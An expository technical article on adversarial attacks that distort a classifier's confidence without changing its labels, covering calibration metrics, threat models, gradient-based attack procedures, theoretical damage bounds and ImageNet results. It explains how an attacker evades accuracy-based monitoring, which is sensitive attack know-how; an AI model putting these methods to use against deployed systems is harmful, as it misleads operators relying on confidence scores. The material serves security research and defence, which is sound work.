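# Adversarial attacks that corrupt a classifier's confidence without changing its predictions

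## Confidence, calibration and what the attacker changes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs by the object they show. Many classifiers are neural networks, which report a confidence with each predicted label. This confidence is the probability the network assigns to that label. People and other software use it to decide whether to act on the label or check it first. A label-preserving confidence attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that alters the confidence, or some other estimate of uncertainty, without changing the predicted label.

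Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built the first attack aimed only at corrupting a classifier's confidence. They illustrate it with two photographs, one of a tank and one of a pair of binoculars. EfficientNet, an image classifier, labels both "tank", with high confidence for the real tank and low confidence for the binoculars, so a user who keeps only the more confident answer keeps the right one. Galil and El-Yaniv then changed the pixels of both pictures by tiny amounts. Both labels stayed "tank", but the binoculars now had the higher confidence. Accuracy on the pair was still one out of two, but the same user would now keep the wrong answer and discard the right one.

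### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a network produces one raw score, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The predicted label $\hat{y}$ is the class with the largest $p_k$, and the confidence $\hat{p}$ is that largest value.

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit to 5 increases the first class's probability to 0.98, and lowering it to 1.1 reduces the probability to 0.45. The predicted label stays the same in all three cases because the first logit is still the largest. An attacker can therefore change the confidence without changing the label by changing how far the largest logit is above the others.

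Entropy summarises the whole set of probabilities instead of the top one:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. For the three sets of logits above, it is 0.83, 0.13 and 1.01, out of a maximum of 1.10. Many systems use entropy as their uncertainty estimate, a score that should be high when a prediction is likely to be wrong.

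The softmax formula does not guarantee that a prediction made with a confidence of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the newer one's was well above it. The paper's explanation is that once a large network labels almost every training example correctly, training can still reduce the loss (the error measure it minimises) by pushing the probabilities of those labels closer to 1. The pattern has persisted. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on stopping rivals from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. An attacker can hardly raise a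 confidence that high, but can lower it across most of the scale.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Low confidence can have different causes. Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from randomness or noise in the data, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds to the coin landing heads or tails, and to the word meaning "head" or "tail". A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but nothing would remove the uncertainty about the coin. For images, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a handwritten mark that could be a 5 or an S (aleatoric) and a mushroom that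 a novice cannot tell from a poisonous one (epistemic).

The distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once the designer adds a second, which removes uncertainty that looked irreducible.

A single network gives one set of probabilities per input, and its entropy cannot be divided between the two causes. The usual way round this is to collect several predictions for the same input. A deep ensemble gets them from several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout, a cheaper method, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, as an approximation to a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. With $M$ predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and their average $\bar{p}$,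 the standard split, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives it, is

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $I$, the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters, is whatever remains after subtracting the average entropy of the members from the entropy of their average. If two networks each give 50% to both of two classes, the members' own entropy accounts for everything and $I$ is zero. If one gives 100% to the first class and the other 100% to the second, the average is still fifty-fifty, but each member's entropy is zero and the whole total counts as epistemic. $I$ measures disagreement.

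Whether disagreement is a good measure of ignorance is in dispute. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reviews findings that mutual information is not at its largest under complete ignorance, and prefers a split of the variance, class by class:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[y_c]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[p_c]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

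*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds that the epistemic term can shrink as models grow, even when they have little training data. This matters less than it might for the study of attacks, because an attacker targets the score that a system acts on, whatever that score measures.

### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

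$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p\big) = p$$

where $y$ is the true label. No finite test set can check this at every $p$, so researchers sort predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence gives a reliability diagram, on which a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of the bins:

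$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. The result depends on how many bins the researcher picks, and opposite errors inside a bin cancel. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.72 and are right 78% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.78 and are right 72% of the time, the bin contributes nothing. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) therefore also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error, which needs no bins. To compute it, they sort predictions by confidence, keep running totals of confidence and correct answers, and divide the largest gap between the two totals by $n$.

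The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_{ik} - o_{ik}\big)^2$$

with $o_{ik}$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Galil and El-Yaniv use this version, which runs from 0 to 2. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, use a top-label version that looks only at the predicted class,

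$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(c_i - \hat{p}_i\big)^2$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. This one runs from 0 to 1, so figures for the two versions do not compare directly. Both mix accuracy with calibration. If an attack holds every label fixed, though, every $c_i$ is fixed too, and any movement in the top-label score must come from the confidence. A related measure, the negative log-likelihood, takes the logarithm of the probability given to the true class and flips its sign. It is also the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training.

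### Ranking and rejection

Good calibration is not enough to make confidence useful. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 confidence to every input has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check.

That choice is the business of selective classification: the system answers when its confidence passes a threshold $\theta$ and refers or rejects the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

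$$\mathrm{coverage}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_\theta(x_i), \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g_\theta(x_i)}{\sum_i g_\theta(x_i)}$$

where $g_\theta(x_i)$ is 1 if the system answers input $x_i$ and 0 if it does not, and $\ell_i$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Lowering the threshold step by step and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Galil and El-Yaniv show one for a small network on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of about 95%. If the user rejects the least confident fifth of the images, the error rate on the remainder falls to about 0.5%.

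The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all $n$ thresholds that the data allow, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\theta}\mathrm{risk}(\theta)$$

A classifier that gets three of four predictions right has an accuracy of 75%, but its AURC depends on where the wrong one ranks by confidence. If the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence, the risks at successive coverages are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.52.

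AURC depends only on the order of the confidences, while ECE depends mostly on their values. An attack that compressed every confidence into a lower range without changing the order would leave AURC unchanged but could greatly increase ECE, so a result on one measure does not carry over to the other.

### How an attacker finds the perturbation

An ordinary adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input $x$, subject to a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

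$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. Under the most common choice, $\ell_\infty$, the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. Under $\ell_2$, it limits the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole image. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets each value move by at most eight levels.

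In a white-box attack the attacker has full access to the model and can compute the gradient, which tells how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It moves every pixel by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss $L$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

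Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each one it projects the result back into the permitted region, written $\Gamma$, if the step has gone outside:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\Gamma}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

PGD is still the standard attack of its type, according to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026).

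A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model, but can compute gradients on substitute models and hope that the resulting perturbation also works on the target. Galil and El-Yaniv do this with an ensemble of substitutes and query the target only for its labels. The attacker can instead query the target and read the returned probabilities. Obadinma and colleagues do this by adapting Square Attack, which tries random square patches of noise and keeps the ones that help the attack.

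To turn any of these into an attack on confidence, the attacker replaces the usual loss with the confidence or uncertainty score and checks that the label hasn't changed. Galil and El-Yaniv take one signed step that raises or lowers the confidence. If the label flips, they halve the step and try again, up to 15 times, and if every attempt flips the label, they leave the image unchanged. Obadinma and colleagues accept a trial change only if it brings the confidence closer to their goal and the label stays the same. Full steps in their PGD version flipped labels too often, so they dropped a random part of each update, at a rate of 0.95 when lowering confidence but only 0.2 when raising it. The higher rate makes sense for lowering confidence because that pushes an input towards the decision boundary, where the label changes, while raising confidence generally pushes the input away.

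Having to preserve the predicted label restricts the attacker, but the goal is also easier to reach. An ordinary attack fails unless it moves the input across the decision boundary. Galil and El-Yaniv note that an attack on confidence does some damage as soon as a single wrong prediction overtakes a single correct one in confidence.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants and may do. Here the attacker may change each input within the budget, and must leave the predicted label $F(x)$ alone. Emde and colleagues write the whole family of attacks as one problem:

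$$\max_{\delta}\; \eta\, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x+\delta), \omega\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\; F(x+\delta) = F(x)$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss for a class $\omega$, which can be the true label or the predicted one. Setting $\eta = 1$ lowers the probability of that class and $\eta = -1$ raises it.

The attacker leaves the labels unchanged to avoid detection. Accuracy depends only on whether labels match the truth, so a monitor that tracks accuracy registers no change. Galil and El-Yaniv imagine a lender that grants loans to the applicants whom its model most confidently expects to repay. Flipping labels would soon raise the error rate, but a saboteur could leave it unchanged by raising only the model's confidence in its wrong approvals, and the lender would go on approving people who default. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and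 colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a corrupted classifier for networks of linked records looks healthy and stays in use because its accuracy is intact. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) offers some evidence from a related problem, in which the model's own provider makes it uncertain about a chosen group of inputs. When the set-up allowed labels to flip, performance dropped and audits based on accuracy easily caught the manipulation.

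An operator who also monitors calibration may detect the attack. Emde and colleagues argue that this gives the attacker another way to do harm, because in a safety-critical setting an alarming calibration figure may lead the operator to withdraw the model for investigation. The attacker would then have shut down the service without changing any predictions.

Not every study requires the attack to leave predictions unchanged. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) limits only the size of the perturbation and lets the attacker alter the uncertainty estimate whether or not the prediction is correct. Omitting the constraint could matter a good deal for attacks that lower confidence, but it makes little difference for attacks that reinforce the predicted class, because those don't push the prediction toward another class.

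### Directions of attack

Obadinma and colleagues name four attacks, and their names have become the usual ones.

| Attack | Effect on confidence | Needs the true label? |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Raises it on every input | No |
| Underconfidence | Lowers it on every input | No |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lowers it on right predictions, raises it on wrong ones | Yes |
| Random confidence | Moves it to a randomly drawn target | No |

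The overconfidence attack minimises $1 - p_{\hat{y}}$, the total probability of all the other classes. The underconfidence attack minimises the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, $p_{\hat{y}} - \max_{j \neq \hat{y}} p_j$. On CIFAR-100, the underconfidence attack cut the mean confidence of a ResNet-50 image classifier from 0.916 to 0.465, while accuracy stayed at 0.881.

Dang and colleagues object that closing the gap between the top two classes does not minimize confidence. Two classes tied at 0.5 fully satisfy the objective, but with 100 classes, confidence can fall as low as 0.01. They instead aim for a uniform distribution over all the classes. The ResNet-50 figure of 0.465 is consistent with their objection, since a near tie between two classes would produce roughly that value.

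The maximum miscalibration attack needs the true label to determine which predictions should get more confidence and which should get less. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack follows the same rule and also needs the label, which they acknowledge is a weakness for large-scale attacks. They suggest using a second accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. They also note that some attackers would not care whether a prediction is correct. The lender's saboteur, for example, could raise confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal. The random attack does less damage in theory, but its scores look more natural, and it does not shift confidence in a fixed direction that could reveal the attack.

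All of these are built from two moves, up and down. Ledda and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, therefore measure a model's exposure by its uncertainty span, the range of uncertainty values that an attacker can produce for one input within the budget:

$$\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} U(x+\delta),\;\; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} U(x+\delta)\Big]$$

$U$ is the uncertainty estimate, usually entropy. An overconfidence attack pushes $U$ toward the lower end of its range, an underconfidence attack pushes it toward the upper end, and a random target must lie between the two.

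### Integrity and availability

Computer security distinguishes harm to a system's integrity, when it does the wrong thing, from harm to its availability, when people can no longer use it. Ledda and colleagues (2023) classify overconfidence attacks as harm to integrity. Their example is software that counts people in a crowd from video and reports how reliable each count is. In very poor light the count may be far too low, and high uncertainty should warn the police to disregard it. An overconfidence attack removes that warning, so the police act on the wrong number. Ledda and colleagues classify underconfidence attacks as harm to availability. If every prediction is marked as doubtful, a doctor must recheck tumour outlines that were fine or stop using the tool.

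The division breaks down when low confidence causes a harmful delay. Dang and colleagues describe a fraudster who opens links to both honest and fraudulent accounts, which lowers a detector's fraud score for him from 99% to 60%. The label is still "fraud", but the score may now be too low for the system to act on automatically, so the case waits for a human reviewer. The extra work for the bank's staff is an availability problem, but if the money leaves the account before anyone reviews the case, the underconfidence attack has also let a fraud through.

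## Theory: how far confidence can move while the label stays fixed

A linear classifier with two classes is simple enough to give exact answers. It multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and arrives at one score:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

A positive score means the first class and a negative score the second. The confidence depends only on how far the score is from zero:

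$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|s|}}$$

This is the softmax formula for two classes whose logits differ by $|s|$.

### A small change to every pixel

Suppose an attacker changes each pixel by some $\delta_i$ no larger than the budget $\varepsilon$. The score then moves by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$, and

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i \delta_i\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

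The attacker reaches this limit by moving every pixel the full $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, or the other way round to lower the score. FGSM makes exactly this change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, therefore point out that for logistic regression, the standard two-class linear classifier, FGSM is the most damaging attack possible within the budget. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) uses the same limit as the baseline for judging a defence. (Pixels that are already fully black or white can move only one way, so on real images the limit can be slightly too high.)

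Suppose an image has a score of 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88, and an attacker can shift the score by at most 1.5. The attacker can then put the score anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5, and the confidence anywhere from 0.62 to 0.97. The label doesn't change because the score stays positive throughout this range. Changing the label would take a shift of more than 2.

| Shift in the score | Confidence if the attacker lowers it | Confidence if the attacker raises it |
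|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Every increase in the budget moves the confidence further, whereas an attack on the label has no effect until the shift passes 2. Lowering confidence also takes a smaller shift than raising it by a similar amount. Starting from a confidence of 0.9, a shift of 0.81 lowers it to 0.8, but raising it to 0.99 takes a shift of 2.40, and no finite shift can raise it to 1. Obadinma and colleagues found the same asymmetry in deep networks, where lowering confidence by ten points took fewer queries than raising it by ten.

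Reversing the confidence ranking of two predictions can take an even smaller shift. Suppose a correct prediction has a score of 2 and a wrong one a score of 1.6, giving confidences of 0.88 and 0.83. Lowering the first score by 0.25 and raising the second by 0.25 changes the confidences to 0.85 and 0.86, so the wrong prediction now ranks higher. The attacker only has to shift each score by just over half the difference between them, however far both are from the decision boundary.

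A change too small to see can shift the score by 1.5 because many small contributions add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With a budget of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.016, each value contributes about 0.0005 to the score, and together they contribute 1.5. If the attacker kept the changes the same size but chose their signs at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the largest shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, as long as the average weight stays the same size.

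"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The maximum shift in a linear classifier's score is the same for every image, so nearly every image had a score smaller in magnitude than that shift. An attacker who wanted to keep the labels could have stopped just short of the boundary and left nearly every prediction at a confidence barely above 0.5.

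### Beyond the linear case

With more than two classes, there is a gap between the predicted class $k$ and each rival $j$, and by the same argument as before, each gap can move by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_{ki} - w_{ji}|$. But closing the gaps to different rivals usually requires different perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an attacker usually cannot find one perturbation that lines up with the weights of every class, so assuming that each output can be moved separately overstates the damage. They expect this assumption to overstate the damage even more for deep networks.

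A deep network has no fixed weights from pixel to score, but over a short enough distance it behaves roughly like a linear function, with the gradient in place of the weights. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, use this to estimate how far confidence can move under an $\ell_2$ budget $R$:

$$|\hat{p}(x + \delta) - \hat{p}(x)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_x \hat{p}(x)\|_2 \, R$$

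They describe it as a first-order approximation, and the linear classifier shows how rough it can be. For that classifier, the gradient of the confidence is $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ times the weights. For the image with a confidence of 0.88, the approximation predicts that a shift of 1.5 will move the confidence by 0.16 in either direction, but it actually falls by 0.26 or rises by 0.09. The approximation fails badly for very confident predictions. At a score of 7, the confidence is 0.999 and the gradient is almost zero, so the approximation predicts that a shift of 6 would lower the confidence by about 0.005. The real drop is 0.27. The tiny gradient does not protect the model from FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign.

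### The largest possible calibration error

How bad could calibration get if the attacker could set every confidence at will and had to leave only the labels alone? Obadinma and colleagues prove that a classifier with accuracy $q$ on $K$ classes can reach an ECE of at most

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

A short proof starts from a form of the ECE that Emde and colleagues use. Multiplying each bin's gap by the number of predictions in it turns the averages into sums:

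$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big|\sum_{i \in B_m}(c_i - \hat{p}_i)\Big|$$

where $c_i$ is again 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|c_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

A right prediction contributes $1 - \hat{p}_i$. The largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to one can't be below $1/K$, so this is at most $1 - 1/K$. A wrong prediction contributes $\hat{p}_i$, which is at most 1. A share $q$ of the predictions is right and a share $1-q$ is wrong, and therefore

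$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; q\Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

The attacker approaches the limit by lowering the confidence of every correct prediction toward $1/K$ and raising the confidence of every wrong one toward 1. The two groups then fall into different bins, where their calibration errors can't cancel. The attacker can't reach the limit exactly, because at a confidence of $1/K$ all the classes are tied and the label is no longer determined.

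A complete maximum miscalibration attack on a ten-class classifier that is right 90% of the time would produce a calibration error of 0.91. The right predictions contribute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the wrong ones contribute 0.1.

An overconfidence attack can do much less damage by this measure. If every prediction has a confidence of 1, they all fall in the same bin, and the ECE is the gap between 1 and the accuracy, $1 - q$. That is 0.10 for the same classifier and 0.03 for one that is right 97% of the time. If the model was initially underconfident, the attack can improve its ECE, as it did in one of Obadinma and colleagues' experiments.

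Lowering every confidence to $1/K$ gives an ECE of $q - 1/K$, or 0.80 in the example. This figure rises with accuracy and with the number of classes. Dang and colleagues likewise conclude, from their analysis of classifiers for linked records, that more accurate models and models with more classes are more vulnerable. The effect of accuracy depends on the attack, however, because the limit for the maximum miscalibration attack, $1 - q/K$, falls slightly as accuracy rises.

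A small change in ECE does not make an overconfidence attack harmless. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE counts a gap of 0.05 the same wherever it occurs. If a model's accuracy is 0.50 where its confidence is 0.55, it makes 50 errors per hundred instead of the 45 it implied. If its accuracy is 0.90 where its confidence is 0.95, it makes 10 instead of 5, twice as many. They propose the calibrated size ratio, which compares each error with the chance of error that the model admitted:

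$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1 - c_i}{1 - \hat{p}_i}$$

A calibrated model has a ratio of about 1. If an attacker sets every confidence of the 90%-accurate classifier to 0.99, the ECE is 0.09 and the ratio is 10, meaning the classifier makes ten times as many errors as its confidences imply. Raising the confidences to 0.9999 increases the ECE only slightly, to just under 0.10, but increases the ratio to 1,000. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that for any data set with at least one error, confidences can be assigned so that the ECE stays below $1/n$ while the ratio is arbitrarily large.

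### Damaging calibration and ranking separately

Take a classifier that makes three right predictions, at confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one wrong prediction at 0.6. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.75, so an ECE computed with a single bin is zero. The wrong answer ranks last, which gives the best AURC possible for this accuracy. An attacker can then do three different things to it:

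| | Right predictions | Wrong prediction | One-bin ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Squeezed | 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.165 | 0.0625 |
| Reordered | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Flattened | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 on average |

An attack can ruin calibration while keeping the ranking perfect by squeezing the confidences together. If it instead gives the wrong answer the highest confidence, it ruins the ranking, but the one-bin expected calibration error (ECE) stays at zero.

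The reordered case depends on using a single bin. With enough data and narrow bins, a group of predictions at 0.9 confidence that are all wrong would show a large gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is calibrated at every confidence level can't rank its wrong answers above its right ones, because higher confidence then means higher accuracy by definition. The flattened case, however, has an ECE of zero with any number of bins, so an attacker who must keep calibration perfect can still remove the ranking, but can't reverse it.

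In the linear classifier, an underconfidence attack lowers the score of every input by the same amount, so the order stays the same and only calibration gets worse. A shift of 0.3, which is too small to flip any of the four labels, changes the confidences above to 0.87, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.53. If the attacker instead uses the same shift to lower confidence in the right predictions and raise it in the wrong one, the wrong one rises to 0.67 and overtakes the weakest right one. AURC more than doubles, from 0.0625 to 0.146, while the one-bin ECE is only 0.02. In a deep network the size of the shift varies from input to input, so even an attack that only lowers or only raises confidence can change the order.

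The range of possible damage to AURC follows from the same kind of reasoning. On a large test set with an error rate of $e = 1 - q$, the best ranking puts all the errors last and the worst puts them first. Averaging the risk over all coverages gives

$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{best}} = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e), \qquad \mathrm{AURC}_{\text{worst}} = e + e\ln\frac{1}{e}$$

For the 90%-accurate classifier, the lowest and highest possible AURC are about 0.005 and 0.33. If every prediction has the same confidence, the expected AURC is $e$, or 0.10. An overconfidence attack that pushes every confidence to 1 would therefore raise AURC to about twenty times its value under a perfect ranking, while ECE would rise to no more than 0.10. In the worst case that Galil and El-Yaniv plot for EfficientNet on the ImageNet photo dataset, a user who kept only the model's most confident 22% of answers would find them all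 wrong.

### Monitoring with one measure

An operator who tracks only ECE can miss a reordering, especially with wide bins, and one who tracks only AURC will miss a squeeze. The squeeze matters a great deal to a system with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the classifier in the table answers three inputs before the attack and none afterwards, but AURC stays the same. Monitoring the spread of confidences, which needs no true labels, would reveal the squeeze but not the reordering, because the reordering assigns the same four confidences to different inputs.

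Work on unattacked models suggests that the separation is not limited to small examples. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) generally found little or no correlation between ECE and AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. In *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), recalibrating classifiers often improved their ECE greatly but left their AURC mostly unchanged.

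Common recalibration methods stretch or compress the confidence scale without changing the order of the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that such methods therefore do little to help a system choose which inputs to reject. Temperature scaling, a widely used method, divides all the logits by a constant. With more than two classes, this can change the order of some inputs, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found the effect negligible in practice. An operator could therefore recalibrate to undo an attack that only compresses the confidence scale, but would need a different source of information to undo one that reorders the inputs.

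### Why real attacks fall short of the limits

The limits on ECE and AURC assume that the attacker can give any input any confidence, which a small budget may not allow. The lowest confidence, $1/K$, is especially hard to reach because all $K$ classes have to tie, and an input pushed towards the decision boundary usually reaches a tie with just one other class first. In Dang and colleagues' tests, even successful attacks left confidence far above $1/K$, which they attribute to the need to preserve the label. Their attacker adds or removes whole links between records, and changing a single link can flip a label. Many of the attacks they adapted from images failed without making any change, mostly on predictions with confidence around 0.55.

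A two-way tie is a more realistic floor for confidence. If confidence in correct predictions can fall only to 0.5, the largest ECE is $1 - q/2$. Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 0.881 on CIFAR-100. For that model, the two-way limit is 0.56, whereas the formula with $K = 100$ gives 0.99. Their maximum miscalibration attack reached an ECE of 0.61. They attribute the shortfall from the theoretical limit to the number of steps they allowed the attack, but the closeness to 0.56 suggests that the two-way tie also limited it.

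A limited budget also changes the best attack on ECE. Suppose a bin contains one right and one wrong prediction, with the wrong one at 0.9, and the attacker can set the right one anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Raising it to 0.8 gives an ECE of 0.35, while lowering it to 0.6 gives only 0.25, because at 0.8 the right prediction's underconfidence offsets less of the wrong one's overconfidence. For the top-label Brier score, the worst case is the lowest attainable confidence for each right prediction and the highest for each wrong one. For ECE, Emde and colleagues have to search over confidences and bins together.

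## Experiments on ranking: making wrong answers look surer than right ones

An attacker can ruin a ranking without searching over bins by following the rule behind the maximum miscalibration attack, which is to lower the confidence of right predictions and raise that of wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv used this rule to build the Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

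### One step per image

Ledda and colleagues write ACE's goal as a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \gamma\, p_{\hat{y}}(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_{\hat{y}}(x+\delta) \ge p_c(x+\delta) \;\text{ for every class } c$$

Here $\gamma$ is 1 for a right prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and the constraint stops any other class from overtaking the predicted one. ACE solves this only roughly. It takes a single step like that of FGSM, with the confidence in place of the loss:

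$$\tilde{x} = x - \gamma\,\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, p_{\hat{y}}(x)\big)$$

If the label flips, the attacker halves the step and retries, up to 15 times, so that accuracy never changes. Each retry starts from the same image and uses the same gradient, so the attack needs one gradient computation and a few label queries.

Because of the halving, the budget $\varepsilon$ overstates the step that the attack takes on many images. Galil and El-Yaniv therefore report an "effective $\varepsilon$", the average step actually used. If half the images take a full step of 0.005 and the other half take 0.0025, the effective $\varepsilon$ is 0.00375. The attack should halve the step mostly for correctly classified images, because it moves only those towards the decision boundary.

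In the black-box version, the attack computes the gradient from an ensemble of ten ResNet50 substitutes. It tries to raise or lower the probability of the label the target model chose, even if a substitute would have chosen a different one. Using ten networks helps because a direction that changes this probability in all of them depends less on the quirks of any one.

### Results on ImageNet

In the black-box setting, ACE raised the AURC of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet from 69.9 to 436.9 with a budget of 0.005, which lets each pixel value move by little more than one of its 256 levels. Galil and El-Yaniv multiply AURC by 1,000, so the share of wrong answers among those a user accepts, averaged over all thresholds, rose from 7% to 44%. Networks of this type get between a fifth and a quarter of ImageNet images wrong, so a random ranking would have an AURC of 200 to 250. The confidence scores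 after the attack therefore ranked answers much worse than chance.

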